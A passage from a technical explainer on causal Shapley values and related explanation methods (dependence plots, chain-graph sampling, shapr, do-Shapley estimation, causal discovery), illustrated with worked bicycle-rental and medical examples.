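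E₀ = E[f(x_S, X_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

E₁ = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

E₂ = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i)]

X_rest stands for the features that are still missing once feature i has come in. E₀ is the expected prediction before the change. For E₁, we put the value x_i into the formula but leave the distribution of the missing features as it was. For E₂, we also let the missing features respond to the change in feature i. Then:

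direct part = E₁ − E₀

indirect part = E₂ − E₁

whole contribution = E₂ − E₀

The total contribution is the usual change in v when feature i joins S. Averaging each part over all feature orderings gives the direct and indirect parts of the feature's Shapley value.

In a marginal Shapley value, the missing features always come from their usual distribution, so E₁ and E₂ are equal and the indirect part is 0 for every formula and dataset.

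### Two days with the same temperature

Suppose a winter day with season −1 and an early autumn day with season +0.5 both have a temperature of −0.2, so the bicycle model predicts 20 rentals below average for both. On both days, the marginal value is 0 for season and −20 for temperature.

For the causal values, we need both orders. On the winter day they give:

| Order | Feature added | E₀ | E₁ | E₂ | Direct part | Indirect part |
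|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | Season | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| Season first | Temperature | −80 | −20 | −20 | +60 | 0 |
| Temperature first | Temperature | 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Temperature first | Season | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

When season comes first, its effect on temperature lowers the expected prediction to −80. Setting the temperature to its actual value of −0.2 then raises the prediction to −20. When temperature comes first, it lowers the prediction from 0 to −20, and season then doesn't change it because the temperature is already set.

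Season's average over the two orders is ½(−80) + ½(0) = −40, all of it indirect. Temperature's average is ½(60) + ½(−20) = +20, all of it direct.

On the autumn day, the expected temperature for the season is +0.4. Season contributes +40 if it comes first and 0 otherwise, so its value is +20. Temperature contributes −60 if it comes second and −20 if it comes first, so its value is −40.

| Day | Season | Temperature | Prediction | Marginal values (season, temperature) | Causal values (season, temperature) |
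|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | −1 | −0.2 | −20 | (0, −20) | (−40, +20) |
| Autumn | +0.5 | −0.2 | −20 | (0, −20) | (+20, −40) |

The sign of temperature's credit changes because the causal version compares the same temperature with different expected temperatures. A temperature of −0.2 is mild for a winter day, when we would expect −0.8, and cold for an early autumn day, when we would expect +0.4.

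A day that is warm for its season can still get a negative causal value for temperature. In this model, that value is 100 × temperature − 40 × season, which is positive only if the temperature is above 0.4 × season. This threshold is halfway between the average for the year, 0, and the expected temperature for the season, 0.8 × season, because temperature is compared with the first in one of the two orders and with the second in the other. For example, a winter day at −0.6 is warmer than the expected −0.8, but its temperature gets a value of −20.

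Lowering the temperature by one unit lowers the prediction by 100 on any day, so the +20 also doesn't mean that cooling the air would raise the prediction.

### The same data with a different causal graph

These causal values depend on the arrow from season to temperature. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could all produce the same data. In each, the formula ignores one feature, X₁, and uses only a correlated feature, X₂. With the numbers from the winter day, X₁ = −1, X₂ = −0.2, the correlation is 0.8 and the prediction is 100 × X₂.

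| Causal structure | Example | Expected X₂ after do(X₁ = −1) | Marginal values (X₁, X₂) | Conditional values (X₁, X₂) | Causal values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ affects X₂ | Season and temperature, for bicycle rentals | −0.8 | (0, −20) | (−40, +20) | (−40, +20) |
| X₂ affects X₁ | Temperature and season, for hotel occupancy | 0 | (0, −20) | (−40, +20) | (0, −20) |
| A hidden common cause affects both | Obesity and sleep apnoea with a shared genetic cause, for hours of sleep | 0 | (0, −20) | (−40, +20) | (0, −20) |
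| Each affects the other | Obesity and sleep apnoea that worsen each other, for hours of sleep | −0.8 | (0, −20) | (−40, +20) | (−40, +20) |

Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Obesity and apnoea appear twice because a correlation between them could come from shared genes or from each affecting the other. If only shared genes cause the correlation, losing weight would not reduce the apnoea, so none of a prediction that uses only apnoea should be attributed to obesity.

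Marginal and conditional values are the same in all four rows because neither depends on the graph. Only the causal values differ between the structures. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and for causal values that choice includes the graph.

Two of these agreements hold for any number of features. Causal values equal marginal values if all correlations come from hidden common causes, and they equal conditional values if all correlations come from mutual influence. Someone who believes that none of the model's features affects any other can therefore calculate marginal values and interpret them as causal.

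The result for mutual influence needs a further assumption. Heskes and colleagues treat the two features as parts of a process that has settled into equilibrium, in which setting one feature changes the other exactly as much as observing it would lead us to expect. Other kinds of mutual influence behave differently. Suppose that:

X₁ = 0.5 × X₂ + U₁

X₂ = 0.5 × X₁ + U₂

If U₁ and U₂ are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the features is again 0.8. But do(X₁ = −1) replaces the first line, so the expected X₂ is −0.5 instead of −0.8, and the causal values are (−25, +5). Knowing that there is an arrow in each direction is therefore not enough to calculate causal values, even if the correlation is known exactly.

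### A formula that uses both features

In the bicycle example so far, conditional and causal values agree. This is only because the formula ignores season. Suppose the company fits a new formula:

prediction, relative to average = 40 × season + 100 × temperature

On the winter day, the prediction is −40 − 20 = −60. Season alone now gives v(season) = −40 − 80 = −120 in both the conditional and the causal version. The versions differ when only the temperature is known:

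- Causal: setting the temperature to −0.2 leaves the expected season at 0, so v(temperature) = −20.
- Conditional: observing a temperature of −0.2 suggests a season slightly on the winter side, 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. This adds 40 × (−0.16) = −6.4, so v(temperature) = −26.4.

The Shapley formula then gives:

| Version | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Season, whole value | Temperature, direct | Temperature, indirect | Temperature, whole value |
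|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −40 | 0 | −40 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Causal | −40 | −40 | −80 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Conditional | −36.8 | −40 | −76.8 | +20 | −3.2 | +16.8 |

All three pairs of values add up to −60. The conditional version moves 3.2 of the negative credit from season to temperature and shows an indirect effect of temperature on the prediction through season, although no such effect exists. Rozenfeld's general formula for conditional values in a linear model with two correlated features gives the same −76.8 and +16.8.

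The difference is only 3.2 here because this day's temperature is close to average. In this model, the difference between the two versions is 16 × temperature. On a winter day with a temperature of −1, the causal values are (−80, −60) and the conditional ones are (−64, −76), so which feature matters more depends on the version.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives another example where causal and conditional values differ. It uses a chain X → M → Y, in which each variable equals the one before it plus some noise, and explains predictions for a case where all three equal 1. For a model that predicts Y from X and M, each feature has a causal and a conditional value of 0.25. A model that predicts X from M and Y uses only M, because Y adds no information about X once M is known. Observing Y = 1 still raises the expected prediction from 0.5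 to 0.778, so Y gets a conditional value of about 0.14. Setting Y to 1 doesn't change M, so Y's causal value is 0.

### Comparison with natural direct and indirect effects

The two-step calculation resembles an older one from epidemiology. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl later adopted the definition under the name "natural direct effect". When a feature comes first in the order, the direct part that Heskes and colleagues calculate for it is a natural direct effect, averaged over the feature's usual values as reference points.

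The indirect part differs slightly from Pearl's natural indirect effect. Pearl keeps the feature at its old value and changes the mediator. Heskes and colleagues change the mediator after the feature's new value is already in the formula:

Pearl: E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

Heskes and colleagues: E[Y(x₁, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))]

The two are equal in linear models but not in general. For the earlier patient whose drug works only with aspirin, Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are both 0. In the two-step calculation, adding the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct part is 0. Letting the aspirin respond then cures the patient, so the indirect part is the full recovery. The parts add up to the total effect only because the indirect part includes the whole effect of combining the drug with aspirin.

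Pearl proves that the total effect of changing X from x₀ to x₁ equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

If X and M have no common cause, the natural effects on a prediction are:

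natural direct effect = Σₘ [f(x₁, m) − f(x₀, m)] × P(m | x₀)

natural indirect effect = Σₘ f(x₀, m) × [P(m | x₁) − P(m | x₀)]

With the formula that uses both features, changing season from 0 to −1 has a natural direct effect of −40, a natural indirect effect of −80 and a total effect of −120.

Season's causal Shapley value on the winter day was only −80, made up of −40 direct and −40 indirect. The indirect part is half of the natural indirect effect because temperature comes before season in half of the orders, and season can't change a temperature that we have already set. Averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects gives the full effect. In a linear example with two features, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds that the resulting asymmetric Shapley value of the cause equals the total effect from a mediation analysis.

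*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that the do-Shapley value, which it equates with the causal Shapley value, "strictly isolates the total causal effect of a feature intervention". This is too strong. A feature with no total effect at all can have a large causal Shapley value, as the earlier diabetes example shows. There, the model's log-odds of diabetes are:

0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109)

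Suppose a patient eats 20 more units of carbohydrates than average at breakfast. If glucose stayed the same, the log-odds would fall by 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2. But the extra carbohydrates also raise glucose by 0.4 × 20 = 8, which raises the log-odds by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the total effect on the prediction is 0. The causal Shapley value is −1.6, because it includes all of the direct effect, −3.2, and only half of the indirect one, +1.6. Martin and Haufe calculated causal Shapley values for their simulated model and also found that a large breakfast got a negative value. They consider this misleading, but the value is more defensible as a description of the model, because carbohydrates do have a negative coefficient in the formula. The total effect is still the right quantity for finding out how eating more would change the prediction.

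The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on how much detail the graph contains. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) considers a model that classifies photographs of people. If the graph contains only the person's youth, the image and the prediction, the entire effect of youth counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses to the graph makes part of the effect indirect, and adding every visible physical feature makes all of it indirect. The total effect is the same in all three graphs. A report of a direct effect, unlike one of a total effect, therefore has to list the other features that were held constant.

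Direct effects still matter when someone plans to remove a causal pathway. In Pearl's example, a manufacturer wants to reformulate a drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and patients would then take only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The natural direct effect predicts how well the new version would work, but a controlled direct effect would not, because it is calculated with every patient taking the same dose of aspirin. Pearl also defines path-specific effects, which allow a change to pass along chosen pathways and block it on the rest, although these can't always be estimated from data.

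### Partial dependence plots

To report direct or total effects, we don't need Shapley values. A common alternative is a partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for temperature, we take every day in the dataset, change its temperature input to a chosen value, leave the other inputs alone and average the predictions. Repeating this for a range of temperatures gives a curve:

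g(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(x, other inputs of day i)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has a separate curve for each day. The height of the average curve at x is the marginal v(S) when S contains only this feature.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observed data:

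E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

C stands for the other features. If the model's predictions are close to the true expected outcomes, the partial dependence plot shows the total effect of X on the outcome itself, provided that:

- X does not affect any of the other features, directly or indirectly;
- the other features block every back-door path, meaning every non-causal connection between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X.

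Season fails the first condition in the bicycle model because it affects temperature. Its partial dependence plot under the original formula is flat, although its total effect on the prediction is 80 per unit.

Zhao and Hastie apply the method to data on 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features block all back-door paths. They fit three kinds of model, and the plots suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, at which point prices drop. Zhao and Hastie don't claim that the drop is causal, because an unmeasured confounder could also produce it.

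In the same data, distance from Boston's employment centres has total and direct effects of opposite signs on house prices. Prices rise with distance overall, and Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect because the other features are unlikely to determine where an area is. The ICE plot shows the direct effect by holding crime and the other features fixed, and there the predicted price falls with distance. People seem willing to pay more to live near the centres when everything else is equal, but central areas usually differ in other ways, perhaps by having more crime. The direct effect is substantial only very close to the centres.

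In a third dataset, on the fuel economy of 398 car models, the partial dependence plots for acceleration all suggest a small effect, but its direction differs between the three predictive models. Each plot describes its own model correctly, but they can't all be right about how acceleration affects fuel economy in real cars, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any one of them.

### Causal dependence plots

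*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) proves that a partial dependence plot always shows the natural direct effect of a feature on the prediction. The result holds without either of Zhao and Hastie's conditions because it is about the model rather than the outcome.

They also propose a total dependence plot, which lets the other features respond. The user supplies an explanatory causal model, a set of functions like the three lines of the bicycle example. For every case in the dataset and every value on the horizontal axis, the procedure is then:

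1. Work out the case's unobserved disturbances from its actual features.
2. Set the chosen feature to the new value and recalculate the features that it affects, keeping the disturbances the same.
3. Put the resulting features into the formula and record the prediction.

The average of the resulting curves is the total effect. On the winter day, for example, season alone would give a temperature of 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, but the actual temperature is −0.2, so the disturbance is +0.6. If the same day had come in early autumn, at season +0.5, its temperature would have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the original formula would have predicted 100 rentals above average instead of 20 below. Averaged over all days, the curve for season rises by 80 rentals per unit, whereas the partial dependence plot is flat.

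In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries:

F = 2P³ + noise

salary = F − P² + noise

Raising parental income, P, from 0.5 to 1 lowers the expected salary by 0.75 directly and raises it by 1.75 through school funding, for a total effect of +1. The partial dependence plot of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, rises slightly with parental income, although the true direct effect is negative. The plot accurately describes the forest, but the forest got the direct effect wrong. The forest's total dependence plot rises more steeply and is closer to the true total effect.

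In the talk *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, Loftus, Bynum and colleagues say that partial dependence and SHAP plots make the total effect look weaker than it is. This is true in the salary example but not in the diabetes example, where the direct effect of breakfast is large and the total effect is 0. A partial dependence plot would exaggerate the total effect there.

The two kinds of plot can slope in opposite directions. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, from the others. They took the causal graph from published biological research. When they raised the level of another protein, PKA, and held the rest fixed, the prediction fell overall, but it rose when they let the proteins that PKA affects respond. A biologist planning an experiment on PKA would therefore expect opposite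 results depending on which plot they used, and even the total dependence plot would match the experiment's result only if the network had learned the biology correctly.

A total dependence plot can also show the effect of a variable that is not an input to the model, as long as the explanatory causal model includes it. In the earlier heart disease case, it can show the effect of the gene, but a partial dependence plot can't because it has no gene input to vary. Some inputs can't change separately. If a model uses population, GDP and GDP per person, one can't change while the other two stay fixed, but the explanatory causal model can include the arithmetic that links them.

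In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Loftus and colleagues also define a plot for the natural indirect effect. It shows the model's prediction when the other features have responded to the chosen feature's new value but the chosen feature itself is back at its original value. They use it to examine a linear regression fitted to simulated data in which X affects a mediator M through the term ½X³. The total dependence of the prediction on X looks cubic, although the regression is linear, and the indirect plot shows that the curve comes from M's response to X.

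One disadvantage of total effects is that, unlike Shapley values, they generally don't add up to the prediction. On the winter day, under the original formula, season has a total effect of −80 and temperature has one of −20, but the prediction is −20, not −100. Each total effect compares the day with an average one, so the cold that winter normally brings counts toward both effects.

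## Drawing the causal graph and estimating interventions from data

A total dependence plot requires a function for every feature that is affected by other features, and few analysts know that much about their data. Heskes and colleagues' procedure for causal Shapley values needs only a rough causal order of the features, one further fact about each group of features, and the training data.

### Sorting the features into groups

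The analyst first lists the features. Jung and colleagues describe how leaving one out changes the graph of the others. If the omitted feature is a mediator, a single arrow from its cause to its effect replaces the arrows into and out of it. If it is a common cause of two listed features, they draw a two-headed arrow between those features to represent the hidden cause.

The next step is to sort the features into groups by causal order. Each feature goes into an earlier group than the features it affects, and features whose order is unknown share a group. For each group with more than one feature, the analyst then has to say whether the correlation that earlier groups don't explain comes from the features affecting each other or only from a hidden common cause.

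Heskes and colleagues applied this to daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with seven features:

| Group | Features | Why the members vary together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days since January 2011 | (only one member) |
| 2 | Two numbers that give the time of year as a point on a circle | Hidden common cause |
| 3 | Temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed, humidity | They affect each other |

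They put all the weather features in one group because they didn't know how these features affect one another.

The result is a causal chain graph, with arrows from earlier groups to later ones and lines without arrowheads between the members of each group. This kind of graph cannot represent a hidden common cause of features in different groups, or a group whose members both affect each other and share a hidden cause.

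### The interventional formula

To calculate v(S), we need the distribution of the missing features after an intervention on the known ones. For each group, let M be its missing features, K its known features and E all the features in earlier groups. Theorem 1 of Heskes and colleagues is then:

P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(M | E) × Π P(M | E, K)

The first product runs over the groups with a hidden common cause, and the second over the groups whose members affect each other. A missing feature always depends on the features in earlier groups, but it depends on the known members of its own group only if the members affect each other. It never depends on features in later groups.

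The proof uses the rules of Pearl's do-calculus for when we can drop an intervention from a formula or replace it with an observation. Setting a feature can't change anything in an earlier group, so we can drop interventions on later groups. Setting a feature in an earlier group has the same effect as observing it, because no hidden cause links the groups. Within a group, we drop the intervention if the features share a hidden cause but don't affect each other, and replace it with an observation if they do affect each other.

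Suppose the bicycle company adds humidity to its formula:

prediction, relative to average = 100 × temperature − 50 × humidity

Humidity is also on a standardised scale. Its average is the same in every season, but it is lower on days that are warm for the season:

expected humidity = −0.5 × (temperature − 0.8 × season)

Season is in the first group, and temperature and humidity are in the second. The winter day from before has season −1 and temperature −0.2. We now give it a humidity of 0.4, so its prediction is −20 − 20 = −40.

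If only season and temperature are known, the expected humidity depends on why temperature and humidity, the second group, vary together. If they do so because areas of high pressure make the air both warmer and drier, setting the temperature doesn't change the humidity. The expected humidity is then 0, and v(season, temperature) = −20. If temperature and humidity affect each other instead, the temperature, which is 0.6 above the winter average, lowers the expected humidity to −0.3, so v(season, temperature) = −20 + 15 = −5.

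### The sampling algorithm

With many features and a complicated model, nobody can work out these averages by hand. Heskes and colleagues estimate them by simulation. For a given set S, their algorithm has these steps:

1. Start a new simulated case, with every feature in S at its actual value.
2. Go through the groups in causal order.
3. If the group has a hidden common cause, draw each missing member from its distribution given the features in earlier groups. Use the actual values of those in S and the values already drawn for the rest.
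4. If the members affect each other, draw the missing ones together, given the earlier groups and the known members of this group. One way to do this is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one feature at a time given the current values of the others.
5. After the last group, put the completed case into the model and record the prediction.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times. The average of the recorded predictions is the estimate of v(S).

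To compute v(temperature), for example, the algorithm first draws a season from the whole year, because season comes earlier and its value is missing. It then draws a humidity. If temperature and humidity share a hidden common cause, the humidity depends only on the drawn season and averages 0, so v(temperature) is −20. If they influence each other, the humidity also depends on the temperature, which is −0.2, and averages 0.1, so v(temperature) is −25.

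Step 3 doesn't quite match the theorem. The algorithm draws the missing members of a group with a hidden common cause independently of each other, but the theorem requires their joint distribution, and features with a common cause are correlated. The difference matters for a formula that multiplies its features, such as 100 × temperature × humidity, but not for one that only adds them. In our example, the average prediction is −18 because humid days tend to be cool for their season, but independent draws give 0. Drawing the missing members together from their joint distribution corrects this error.

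### The graph behind each familiar method

Causal values equal marginal values if all correlations come from hidden common causes, and conditional values if they all come from mutual influence. This is because all the features are in one group in both cases, so the interventional formula reduces to P(M) in the first case and P(M | K) in the second.

For the winter day with a humidity of 0.4, the four graphs give:

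| Assumed graph | Season | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season first; temperature and humidity share a hidden cause | −40 | +20 | −20 |
| Season first; temperature and humidity affect each other | −36.7 | +24.4 | −27.8 |
| One group with a hidden common cause (marginal values) | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| One group with mutual influence (conditional values) | −37.2 | +25.5 | −28.3 |

In this example, no share changes by more than 8 depending on whether we assume that the weather features have a hidden common cause or that they influence each other. Whether we place season before the weather in the causal graph affects the shares much more.

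### Estimating the conditional distributions

Once we have settled on a graph, the formula contains only ordinary conditional distributions, which we can estimate from the training data. Software for conditional Shapley values already estimates such distributions, so Heskes and colleagues only had to change the sampling step of an existing package, shapr. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the package's current version, which offers several ways to estimate the distributions.

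The Gaussian approach assumes that the features have a joint normal distribution. The missing features then also have a normal distribution, with the mean

μ_M + Σ_MK Σ_KK⁻¹ (x_K − μ_K)

where μ stands for the averages, Σ for the covariances and K for all the features we condition on. For season and temperature, this is the familiar 0.8 × season. Heskes and colleagues used this approach for the Washington data. It is fast but unsuitable for features with skewed distributions or several peaks.

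A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption that the features are jointly normal. It converts each feature to a normal scale by its rank in the data, draws the missing features on that scale, and converts them back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, and the method assumes normality only for the relationships between features.

The empirical approach draws from real training cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the case under study in the known features. By default, it keeps only the closest cases, which together make up about 95% of the total weight.

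Other approaches learn the distributions with a model. One fits a decision tree for each set of known features to predict the missing ones, then draws from the training cases in the same leaf. With n features, this takes up to 2ⁿ − 2 trees. Another trains a single neural network, a variational autoencoder, to fill in any combination of missing features. If every feature is categorical, counting how often each combination occurs is enough.

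The package can also estimate the conditional v(S) directly, without estimating the distributions, by using regression to predict the model's output from the known features. But regression doesn't produce the draws that the sampling algorithm for causal values needs.

To compare approaches, shapr reports the average squared difference between the actual predictions and the estimated v(S). A lower score means a better estimate of the conditional v(S), although the best possible score is unknown. In simulations, approaches with low scores tended to produce Shapley values close to the true ones. But the score is a poor guide for causal values, because the conditional expectation always minimises the squared difference, so a correct causal v(S) can score worse than a conditional one.

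### What shapr asks of its user

A user of shapr has to supply five things:

- the model;
- the cases to explain;
- the training data;
- the approach for estimating v(S);
- the average prediction, for which Jullum and colleagues recommend the average outcome in the training data.

Users can add causal knowledge through three further settings, which specify the ordered groups, whether each group has hidden common causes, and whether to limit the calculation to orders in which causes come before their effects. All three are off by default, so the default output is conditional Shapley values.

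The calculation is slower than for marginal values, but manageable for a few features. The Washington data have seven features and therefore 2⁷ = 128 sets of features. Jullum and colleagues took 9.8 seconds to explain the predictions for 146 days with the tree approach, using 40 of the sets and 1,000 draws for each. When they let the program run until the estimates were stable, it stopped after 90 sets.

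With more features, shapr samples the sets instead of going through all of them. Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem, which shapr solves approximately from the sampled sets. It samples each set together with its complement and corrects the weights for the sampling. In earlier tests, these two improvements let it match the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many sets. Users can also group features, for example under "weather", and get one Shapley value for each group.

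### When data cannot determine an effect

The chain-graph procedure always returns an answer because it excludes the cases where observational data can't provide one. An interventional quantity is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables are enough to determine it. In the simplest case where a quantity isn't identifiable, a variable and something it directly affects share a hidden common cause.

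Suppose that weight affects sleep apnoea and that unmeasured genes affect both. On standardised scales:

apnoea = b × weight + effect of genes and other causes

If the correlation between weight and apnoea is 0.8, then b, the effect of weight on apnoea, plus the part of the correlation due to the genes must equal 0.8. We can estimate only this sum from the data, so lowering a person's weight by one unit might lower apnoea by 0.8 units, by 0.3 or not at all. We can't find out which by collecting more data of the same kind, but we could by running an experiment or measuring the genes.

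The chain-graph procedure would put weight and apnoea into one group, and the analyst would then choose between a hidden cause and mutual influence. If both are present, neither choice gives the right effect.

Unmeasured confounding is less of a problem for explaining a prediction than for explaining an outcome. In the subscription example, the customer's unmeasured need for the product biases estimates of what makes people renew, but it is a problem for causal Shapley values of the prediction only to the extent that it is a common cause of several features.

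Algorithms can decide whether any given effect is identifiable, but running one on all 2ⁿ effects behind the do-Shapley values quickly becomes impossible as n grows. Jung and colleagues prove that all the effects are identifiable if no variable is connected by a chain of hidden common causes to any variable it directly affects. A computer can check this condition in time proportional to n³. Weight and apnoea fail it because the genes connect them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a graph that fails it might still allow the calculation.

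*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that, after removing every feature that has no effect on the outcome, the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each remaining feature alone is identifiable. With 20 remaining features, an analyst can run 20 checks before training any causal model, instead of up to about a million during the analysis.

### Estimating do-Shapley values

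If there are no hidden common causes, the effect of setting the features in S on the outcome is:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_rest] × Π P(xᵢ | features before i)

The sum is over all values of the missing features, and the product is over the missing features. This is the interventional formula for a chain graph with one feature in each group, except that it uses the expected outcome instead of the model's prediction.

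Jung and colleagues developed three ways to estimate the effects of interventions from data. The first, inverse probability weighting, averages the outcomes of real cases that have the required values and gives more weight to cases whose values were unlikely. The second fits a series of regressions that predict the outcome and average over the missing features one at a time. Each of these gives wrong estimates if the model it relies on is wrong. The third, based on double machine learning, combines the first two and converges to the true value if either the probabilities or the regressions are right.

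They tested the estimators on simulated data with three features and 100 to 1,000 cases. With well-fitted models, all three performed about equally well. When the researchers added errors to the fitted models, double machine learning had the smallest errors, and it still converged when one of its two parts was misspecified. They also calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order of the features and the true order, which is −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

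| Causal graph | do-Shapley values, double machine learning | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Some hidden common causes, but all effects identifiable | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| No feature affects another | 0.93 | 0.52 |

In two of the three graphs, conditional values ranked the features closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order itself. However, the test used only three features, and the method needs separate estimates for every set of features, with formulas that depend on the graph.

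### One causal model for every set

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* uses one causal model instead of deriving a separate formula for each set of features. The model has a function for each variable and follows the structure of the assumed graph. The method trains this model until it reproduces the distribution of the data. To estimate v(S), it sets the features in S to their actual values and runs the model forward many times.

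The trained functions need not match the true ones. If an effect is identifiable, every model with the right graph and distribution gives the same answer. If it isn't, the program still produces a number, but that number depends on arbitrary details of the model, so the check for identifiability has to come first.

In a test of four kinds of causal model on simulated data, repeated 30 times, the models that fitted the distribution better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values. A linear model did poorly because the data were not linear. Two flexible kinds of neural network did well, and one of them could also handle hidden common causes.

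The graph can also reduce the number of sets to evaluate. In the first bicycle model, season affects the prediction only through temperature, so once the temperature is set, setting the season has no further effect, and v(season, temperature) = v(temperature). A program can remove such redundant features from a set before running the causal model, and reuse the stored result whenever the same reduced set comes up. On random graphs with 8 to 20 features, where each possible arrow had a 25% chance of being present, this was about ten times as fast as evaluating every set from scratch and twice as fast as storing results without removing redundant features.

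The time savings were smaller with 100 features. Training the causal model took 16 seconds. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders of the features took 26 minutes without stored results, over 25 minutes with them, and just over 21 minutes when the program also removed redundant features. Storing results probably helped little because there are so many possible sets of features that few come up twice in 1,000 orders. The average estimation error was about 0.0003.

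Even exact do-Shapley values explain only the expected outcome, not the actual one. Suppose the expected number of rentals on a certain day is 20 below average, but the actual number is 50 below. If the outcome equals a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, the remaining −30 is the do-Shapley value of the noise and can be listed separately in the explanation.

### Exact computation

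*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* extends the idea of redundant features by sorting all 2ⁿ feature sets into classes whose members have the same v(S) because of the graph. In a chain of ten features that ends in the outcome, setting several features has the same effect as setting only the one nearest the outcome. The 1,024 sets therefore fall into 11 classes, one for each feature that can be nearest the outcome and one for the empty set.

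The algorithm finds the classes without listing all the sets. It starts from the set of all features and finds those that can still affect the outcome when all the others in the set are fixed. Removing any one of these leads to a new class, and repeating this step reaches every class. A feature's do-Shapley value is then a weighted sum of v over the classes, where each class's weight depends on how many sets of each size it contains. The running time is proportional to the number of classes.

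If there are too many classes, the user can limit the number of evaluations. The program then uses each evaluation on a new class and estimates the Shapley values from the classes it has found. The 2026 paper reports tests on 156 real datasets, in which the number of classes was often far below 2ⁿ. As the limit approached the number of classes, the errors fell to a small fraction of the best general methods' errors. Once the limit reached that number, only rounding errors remained, while the general methods still had noticeable errors with twice as many evaluations.

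These tests measure the computation, not whether the explanation is true, because the researchers learned a causal graph from each dataset, fitted a causal model to it and treated that model as correct. They also chose datasets small enough to check every set.

Neither shortcut saves time for predictions if the model uses all of its features. Each feature then has a direct arrow to the prediction, so none is ever redundant and every set forms its own class. The shortcuts help with outcomes that have few direct causes, or with models that use only some of the features in the graph.

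### Graphs learned from data

All of these calculations assume the graph is known. When nobody knows the causal order, a program can try to learn it from the data. One of the oldest methods, the PC algorithm, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line if the two are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then looks for colliders, which leave a distinctive pattern of independences, and uses them to work out the direction of some of the remaining lines.

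The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow, rather than two effects that happen to cancel out. Even when both assumptions hold, it often can't determine the direction of every line. In the chain season → temperature → rentals, season and rentals are independent on days with the same temperature. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if temperature affects both season and rentals, so the algorithm would leave both lines without arrowheads.

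A companion method called IDA estimates an effect for every graph that remains possible. If increasing season by one unit changes rentals by 80 in the first graph, IDA returns 80 for that graph and 0 for the other two. Anyone who knows that neither rentals nor temperature can change the season can discard the zeros.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods with Shapley values. They learn the graph with PC and estimate v(S) by drawing the missing features in causal order, using linear regressions with normal noise. They then multiply each feature's Shapley value by its share of all the estimated effects on the outcome, and rescale the results to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

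The multiplication changes what the values mean. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome gets 0 even if the model uses it heavily, so the values don't fully explain why the model made a prediction.

The rescaling can also produce strange results. In the first bicycle model, the causal values for the winter day with a temperature of −0.2 are −40 for season and +20 for temperature. If the effects on actual rentals are 80 and 100, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56, and the weighted values are −17.8 and +11.1. These add up to −6.7 instead of −20, so the method multiplies both by 3.

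| Temperature on the winter day | Prediction | Causal values (season, temperature) | Values after weighting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −20 | (−40, +20) | (−53, +33) |
| −0.05 | −5 | (−40, +35) | (+53, −58) |

On the slightly warmer day, the weighted values add up to +1.7, but the prediction is −5. The method has to multiply the weighted values by −3, which reverses both signs, so winter now appears to raise the prediction. At a temperature of −0.08, between those of the two days, the method would have to divide by 0.

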